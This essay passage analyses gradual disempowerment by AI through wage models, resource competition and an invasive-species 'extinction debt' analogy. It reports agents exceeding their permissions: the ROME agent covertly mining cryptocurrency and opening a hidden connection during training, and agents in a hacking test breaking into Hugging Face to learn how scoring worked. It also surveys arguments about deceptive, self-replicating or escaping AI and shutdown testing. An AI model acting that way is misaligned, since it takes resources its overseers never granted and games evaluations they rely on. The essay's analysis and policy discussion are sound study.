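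### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because governments and companies need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

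For example, farmers, shippers and baristas provide a cup of coffee because they want wages, and customers can pay for it because they earn wages too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach consumers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Workers might also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the shift to AI.

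Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and the labour that runs the economy. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which rely largely on oil income. The paper describes most citizens of these countries as living in abject poverty, but that is wrong for Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. Saudi citizens cannot vote out their rulers, but the rulers spend much of the oil money on them. This suggests that people could lose power and still live well.

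Kulveit and colleagues call that outcome relative disempowerment. The part of their argument closest to resource competition is absolute disempowerment, in which people would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event does this, such as a very capable system seizing control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and lost trust weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kulveit's scenario needs no trigger, and people could pass the point of no return while daily life still looked normal, like a species in extinction debt.

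In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feared losing their livelihoods would probably organise, strike and vote, and serious conflict could come long before the economy stopped needing them. Following the historian Alex Roland, he argues that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. It is unclear how much resistance would achieve, and Jedlička's historical examples cannot settle the question because people in the past could still withhold their labour.

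### Wages below the cost of living

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the most precise version of the economic argument. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace people at every kind of work. He starts from a standard equation for a country's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is

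*a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*

Because *a* is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3. If AGI multiplied the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 94%. If capital also grew 1,000-fold, wages would still fall by half, because *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. The remaining 0.1 represents land and other inputs that nobody can make more of. Technology would then have to become twice as productive to restore the original wage.

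When wages fall below what people need to live on, the number of workers eventually shrinks and wages recover. AGI would remove this floor on wages, because they could fall to the cost of running a machine. Barnett thinks technical progress could keep wages high for many years, but not forever, because progress must eventually reach physical limits. He guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He did not derive these odds from the equation.

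The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith made this case in 2024 in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Econlib, an economics website, similarly argues that we should expect jobs to survive because people are limited by time and AI by computing power.

Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans, while a person can write one of either in an hour. The computer gives up five contracts for each lesson plan it writes, but the person gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave some lesson plans to people. But nobody will pay a person more for a lesson plan than the price of the computing time it saves, which is a twentieth of an hour. If computing costs $2 an hour, the person earns at most ten cents an hour. If it costs $2,000 an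 hour, the person can earn up to $100.

Comparative advantage therefore predicts that people will have work, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Barnett makes the same point. Smith did not claim that it would, and in a 2026 repost on his blog, Noahpinion, he stresses that well-paid jobs are possible, not certain. He also concedes that people could be in trouble if they had to outbid AI for electricity and farmland. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, likewise argues that the market for computing power would set wages for mental work.

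Wages do better in other models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises one by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI takes over all the work that growth depends on. Total wages end up no lower than before AGI, although workers' share of income approaches zero. For example, if that share fell from 60% to 1% while the economy became 60 times as large, workers would earn the same total as before.

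Restrepo's result differs from Barnett's mainly because output keeps pace with computing power in Restrepo's model, while fixed land and energy limit it in the long run in Barnett's. Even a constant real wage might not be enough to live on if machines bid up the price of land. A worker's pay could buy the same overall amount of goods, mostly cheap digital services, while food became unaffordable.

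Two other papers change the assumptions. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep essential physical work for a long time if robots need far more computing power to do it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI raises wages but reduces workers' share of income if it is a fairly good but not excellent substitute for them. This means a value between 1 and 3 on the paper's measure of substitutability if physical capital accounts for a third of output. AGI as Barnett defines it would be far above 3.

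### Who would own the machines

Falling wages would matter much less to people who lived on other income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes AI as "artificial labour", which does a worker's tasks but can be owned and accumulated like machinery. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation could make wages collapse but expect most people to be much better off, partly because they would have income from investments. They wrote it for the blog of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

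The strongest critique of Kulveit's argument also starts from ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that competition gives no company a reason to let its AI own property. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. A few people might then control nearly everything, but humanity as a whole would not lose control unless AI systems disobeyed or deceived their owners. The critique estimates that everyone losing power to obedient AI is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by disobedient systems.

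David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, partly conceded this in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep "some small rent forever", though they would be very vulnerable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how the owners might still lose out. People could come to accept AI systems that flatter them while pursuing the systems' own goals. Those who objected could end up using AI less and controlling a shrinking share of the economy.

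Human ownership does not protect people who own nothing. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to increase inequality without limit, in favour of the descendants of today's most patient AI investors. They see a worldwide progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that the argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

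*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, is more optimistic about politics. It notes that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments could direct aid to those who lose their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would have as much influence once governments no longer needed the voters' work. Both agree that redistribution could keep people fed, but they disagree about whether anyone could force a government to continue it.

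### Electricity, chips and jobs today

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's consumption, and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17%. These totals include data centres that handle email, banking and video, so AI's share is smaller.

The effects are much larger in some places. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office, and the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In 2022 London's city government warned that some housing projects in the west of the city might wait until 2035 for a grid connection, partly because data centres had reserved the capacity. Grid companies later found ways to connect many smaller developments sooner. The Irish limits are an example of the resistance that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios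 leave out.

The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. In the eastern United States, the grid operator PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when demand is high. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to data centres, both existing and forecast. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so more customers can share it. That advantage can disappear when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations and lines.

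Memory chips are a clearer case of one use displacing another. AI processors need a special kind of memory that takes roughly three times as much factory capacity to make, per unit of storage, as ordinary memory. As manufacturers shifted production to it, ordinary memory became scarce and its price rose steeply. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

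Economists disagree about how much AI has affected jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that, in US payroll records, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", put the gap at 19%. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom might explain some of this gap, although the researchers tried to account for shocks to individual firms. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records. Their study mostly covered people who already had jobs, so it could have missed a fall in hiring of beginners.

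All of this demand comes from companies run by people. Managers decide to build data centres, investors pay for them, and customers buy the services, so a family waiting for a grid connection is competing with a company. These figures show that AI's needs can already raise costs for other users, but not that AI agents are competing for resources for themselves.

### Agents that took resources without permission

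There are a few documented cases of agents using resources without authorisation. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one that happened while they were training an agent called ROME. Without being told to, the agent diverted some of the processors it was running on to mining cryptocurrency. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. A security system detected the unusual network traffic, and the researchers then tightened their controls.

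In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They used another company's computers without permission, but apparently to do well on the test rather than to build up resources.

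The agents in both cases neither kept what they took nor used it to gain more, unlike an invader that spreads from one patch to the next. The ROME case is closer to what Critch and Kulveit's group fear, because the agent diverted computing power from its owner's purpose. But it happened inside one company's training system, and nobody outside went without electricity or chips because of it.

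## Whether delayed extinction is a good model for slow harm from AI

Researchers and journalists have compared AI systems with invasive species since at least 2023, but most of them had escape or rapid spread in mind. Nobody appears to have worked out the comparison between people living with AI and a native species that looks healthy for a century while it is dying out.

### Invaders, feral goats and farm animals

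Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competing companies and armies will keep whichever AI agents serve them best, and that these will tend to be agents that deceive people and gain power. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will often do better. Oversight would fade in small steps. A company whose system had needed no correction for months would stop checking it, then give it vaguer goals, and later let it use bank accounts and hire and fire staff.

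*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) comes closer to the idea of slow competition. It likens AI systems, which don't sleep or get bored, to a new species of human that would eventually have more influence over the future than the old one. It concludes that AI could become "like an invasive species", and that this might happen gradually without people ever deciding on it.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning systems that copy themselves with inherited differences and so undergo natural selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, announced that such systems may soon emerge. The part of the argument closest to resource competition, as reported in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, is that people and AI already share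 energy, computing power and data, and that AI systems that copied themselves would in time divert resources people need.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks domestication is a better comparison so far. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says developers choose the tests that an AI model must pass and decide which models to copy, much as farmers decide which animals breed. But he and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that very capable systems "going feral" and reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger society.

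Other writers have compared AI to feral or invasive species since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, treated the break-in as a sign that an AI system might escape. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, cited imported goats that ran wild and destroyed the vegetation of their islands. But goats eat plants rather than compete with them, and if AI harmed people in that way, the harm would come with little delay.

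Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard, describes a more gradual danger. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he says it may come from swarms of fairly low-risk agents that do harm only "over time and in the aggregate". None of these writers asks whether people could be in something like an extinction debt. The argument below is an inference from the ecology and has no field evidence.

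### What a committed loss would require

A species is in extinction debt when it no longer has enough resources for births to replace deaths, but its members live long enough to hide the shortfall from observers who count survivors instead of checking how many are being replaced.

| Condition | In an invaded landscape | Possible equivalent for people |
|---|---|---|
| Resources below a threshold | Too little free habitat for new populations to replace lost ones | Income from every source too low to pay for food, housing and energy |
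| Slow turnover | Old trees outlive the conditions in which seedlings grew | Savings, homes, pensions and long careers outlast the conditions that paid for them |
| Observers who count survivors | A botanist lists the species as present | A government reports total employment and average income |

Income is the easiest of these to match, because the cost of staying alive sets a natural threshold. Land and energy matter to most people through their prices. An office worker doesn't compete directly with a data centre for a field, but pays more for food or housing if the data centre and its power supply push up the price of land.

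Bargaining power also has a threshold, though nobody can measure it well. Workers lose that power when replacing them costs an employer less than meeting their demands. The effects could take decades to appear because laws change slowly. A pension that unions won when a strike could close the ports may survive long after machines run the ports, and a survey of workers' rights in that period would show them intact.

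Falling birth rates are the most literal human parallel to delayed extinction in plants, but they are the least useful one. If women had 1.5 children on average and needed about 2.1 to replace the population, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, 8 billion people would become about 280 million, still far from extinction. The causes also differ, because plants produce fewer seeds when they are short of light, whereas human birth rates have generally fallen as people became richer. Low birth rates were common in wealthy countries long before AI, so a further fall would be poor evidence that AI was pushing people below a threshold.

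The comparison therefore works better for the loss of an independent livelihood than for the death of the last person. That loss could take several forms, including a merger with AI. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. Their model is the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. People would not count as extinct after such a merger, but they might no longer be able to live apart from the machines.

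### A household that gets richer for 48 years

Suppose that a household spends 10% of its income on essentials such as food, rent and electricity. Their price rises 5% a year, its income rises 2% a year, and all other prices stay the same. If the household always buys the same quantity, essentials take this share of its income after *t* years:

0.10 × (1.05/1.02)^*t*

The share reaches 1 when *t* = ln 10 / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 79 years. The table shows the household's path to that point from a starting income of 100.

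| Year | Income | Cost of essentials | Essentials' share | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| 20 | 149 | 27 | 18% | 122 |
| 40 | 221 | 70 | 32% | 150 |
| 60 | 328 | 187 | 57% | 141 |
| 70 | 400 | 304 | 76% | 96 |
| 79 | 478 | 472 | 99% | 6 |

The amount left over grows for about 48 years, to roughly 155. It falls below its starting level only in about year 71, and then disappears in less than a decade. Anyone who measured living standards by what people had left to spend would report steady progress for almost half a century. The share would give an earlier warning, since it doubles in 24 years.

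Like an extinction debt, this harm appears late. But a native species in extinction debt will eventually die out even if the invader takes no more patches, whereas the household runs out of money only if prices keep growing faster than its income. If both grew at the same rate from year 40 on, essentials would stay at 32% of its income indefinitely.

The gap would be hard to sustain, because after 79 years essentials would cost 47 times as much as at the start. Almost any way of producing more electricity or food would be profitable long before then, so suppliers would probably expand and slow the price rise. Land is the exception, because a higher price does not create much more of it. If prices rose 3% a year instead of 5%, the household would last about 236 years, and at 2% the share of its income spent on essentials would never rise.

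Doubling the household's income once, or halving the price of essentials once, would only postpone the end by 24 years if the growth rates stayed the same. To prevent it, a government would have to change those rates. It could tie income support to the price of essentials and pay for it with a tax on land or on the electricity AI companies use, since the revenue would tend to rise with those prices. It could also reserve part of the electricity supply for homes. The household could protect itself by owning some of what was becoming scarce, such as land or shares in a power company, or by cutting its consumption by 3% a year. It might manage such cuts in electricity for a while, but not in food.

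The rates could also be worse. If income fell 2% a year, as it might if AI drove wages down, essentials would take up all of it in about 33 years.

### What people can do that plants cannot

The largest difference is that people, unlike plants, can act on a forecast. They can organise, vote and save before they are poor, which makes a committed loss less likely. Foresight helps less when anyone who acts alone would lose out, as when companies automate because their rivals do. Ravetz and colleagues also warn that trying to control a system that has gone feral can make it more dangerous, though they think people may still stop it if they recognise the problem early.

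Laws can act on the invader as well as on the natives. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose limiting the replication of AI systems and treating model variants as genetic material, according to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. TechRadar's summary of their paper adds that any imperfect control on reproduction favours the systems that get around it, much as antibiotics favoured resistant bacteria. This problem arises only if the systems reproduce with inherited differences, and a tax on data centres would not cause it on its own.

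Ownership has no ecological equivalent. A shrub does not benefit from the growth of the vine above it, but a person can own a share of the machines that took their job and profit from them. People who own nothing are closer to the shrub's position, unless a government supports them.

Unlike native plants, which can't add light to a hillside, people can also increase the supply of what they compete for. A country short of electricity can build power stations. How much this helps depends on who buys the extra supply. If AI companies outbid households for the electricity from each new station, a country could double its output without lowering household bills.

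Together, these differences make the plant a pessimistic model, mainly for people who own assets or whose government responds to them.

### What AI systems can do that plants cannot

AI systems can spread much faster than plants, some of which count as invasive after moving little more than 100 metres in 50 years. Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that an agent with access to its weights, the numbers that make up the model, can copy them exactly using few resources. Faster spread would shorten the delay, so people might have years to react rather than the centuries botanists have had.

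But a copied file does nothing without a computer to run on. Hintze thinks covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because of the computing power it needs, although better hardware may change this. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that advanced chips are scarce and AI agents would need human help to get many more of them. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' weights never left OpenAI's machines, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026).

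The number of agents may also matter. According to *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), collaboration means that AI agents can take off only above a certain population. Some plants and animals have a similar threshold, and decline below it because there are too few of them to find mates or defend themselves. If that holds for AI agents, a handful of escaped ones would probably die out, and people would have a reason to act while the agents were still few.

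The forecasts of rapid evolution are harder to judge. Hendrycks expects that several generations of AI could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. Hintze's experiments suggest that it is hard for AI to copy itself quickly and also evolve, because exact copies give selection no variation to act on. To produce variation, he had small language models write out a program that trained their successors. In three generations of the simplest version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every change in the others was fatal. Reproducing a larger model by having it teach its successor takes billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, which he considers infeasible for now.

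AI systems don't need natural selection to improve, though, because developers improve them on purpose. In that respect they resemble Boudry's farm animals. But HUN-REN points out that people select AI for cognitive ability, which may weaken their control over it, whereas breeders have mostly selected plants and livestock for other traits.

A second reason for worry is that AI may overlap with human workers more than invasive plants overlap with native ones. Native and invasive plants often persist together because different things limit them. AI that could do nearly all human work would leave few such differences in the labour market, and the better competitor could take almost every job. Hintze says we cannot yet answer whether AI and people share a niche. They might overlap almost completely as workers, but they overlap much less as consumers, since machines use electricity, land and water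 but not food. Losing every job would resemble competitive exclusion only if people had no other way to pay for food.

Some AI systems also change the places where they work. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls them "niche constructors" and gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which alters software in ways that create new possibilities for its own later work. Fire-prone grasses do something similar. If companies rebuilt their software, contracts and offices around AI agents, a person might be unable to do the work even for free. Removing the agents would not bring back the old procedures or the people who knew them. Such changes make the harm faster and harder to reverse, and they could affect people whose work never overlapped with AI. But the grasses' effect on Hawaiian soil faded within about two decades. An AI that made software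 easier for people to understand would also have the opposite effect.

### Telling a committed loss from an adjustment

Economies often go through painful changes and then recover. Useful indicators would distinguish such a change from a lasting decline, and most of them measure whether losses are being replaced rather than how much has survived.

| Indicator | Adjustment | Committed loss |
|---|---|---|
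| First jobs | Hiring of beginners falls in some occupations and rises in others within a few years | Each new group of school leavers does worse in most occupations |
| Essentials' share of poor households' income | Rises, then levels off as supply grows | Keeps rising while other buyers take the new supply |
| Income other than wages | Reaches people who have no savings | Stays with a small group of owners |
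| Turning an AI system off | Companies and governments can do it at a bearable cost | Nobody can run the service without it |
| Public support | Expands as jobs disappear | Shrinks, and voters cannot restore it |

First jobs are a sensitive measure because careers are long. If people in an occupation work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of them retire each year. If employers halve their hiring, the number of beginners falls by half, but the workforce shrinks by only about 1.25% of its original size each year and is still at seven eighths of that size after a decade. The gap economists have found for American workers aged 22 to 25 is a measurement of this kind. It covers only a few years and the occupations most exposed to AI, so it is consistent with either column of the table.

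The nearest equivalent to a weeding experiment is testing whether people can still turn an AI system off. Joseph says this requires tracing a harmful act to a particular agent, finding the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and having a way to force that hardware to shut down. A government could rehearse each step. A service that depends on AI could also run without it for a day to see what fails.

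Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, offer a model for how precise an indicator should be. They would check every powerful agent system for five properties:

- the ability to start new copies of itself
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist from one version to the next
- ways of changing these
- pressures that favour some versions over others
- access to outside systems such as browsers or cloud computers

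The proposed checklist would make a system's release depend on limits set in advance, such as no acquisition of cloud computing without human approval, and on tests showing that it can be shut down. It covers evolution and escape. An equivalent for livelihoods would need numerical limits, such as the share of income that would trigger new support for the poorest fifth of households.

Rana and Singh want such thresholds because a warning without them may be "persuasive but difficult to enforce". Such a warning may also be impossible to refute. Bad news on living standards would support a claim that people are already in a slow decline, but good news would not count against it, because the household in the example had 48 years of good news. The same problem weakens claims about extinction debts in plants.

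In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend acting without such evidence, arguing that nobody should wait until the risks are "conspicuously imminent". They cite the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which, as they quote it, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration by saying that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Cheap measures, such as keeping records of AI systems or rehearsing a shutdown, easily meet the Rio standard, but a measure that gave up large benefits would need evidence about how likely the harm is.

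Past experience offers some evidence but cannot settle the matter. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that computer viruses and worms have been spreading on their own since the 1980s, sometimes in forms designed to keep changing, and have not taken over the internet. This is fair evidence about software that copies itself, but weaker evidence about AI agents, which can plan. It has little bearing on a slow squeeze on incomes, which could happen without self-copying software.

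Early data would not settle the question either. If prices rose by 5% a year for ten years, essentials would take about 13% of the household's income at the end of that decade, whether prices then slowed to match incomes or kept rising for another 70 years. Until then, the two paths would differ mainly in what suppliers were building and who had already contracted to buy it. By year 20, the share would be 18% if prices had kept rising and still 13% if they had slowed, so a forecast of the share in a specific year could be proved wrong.
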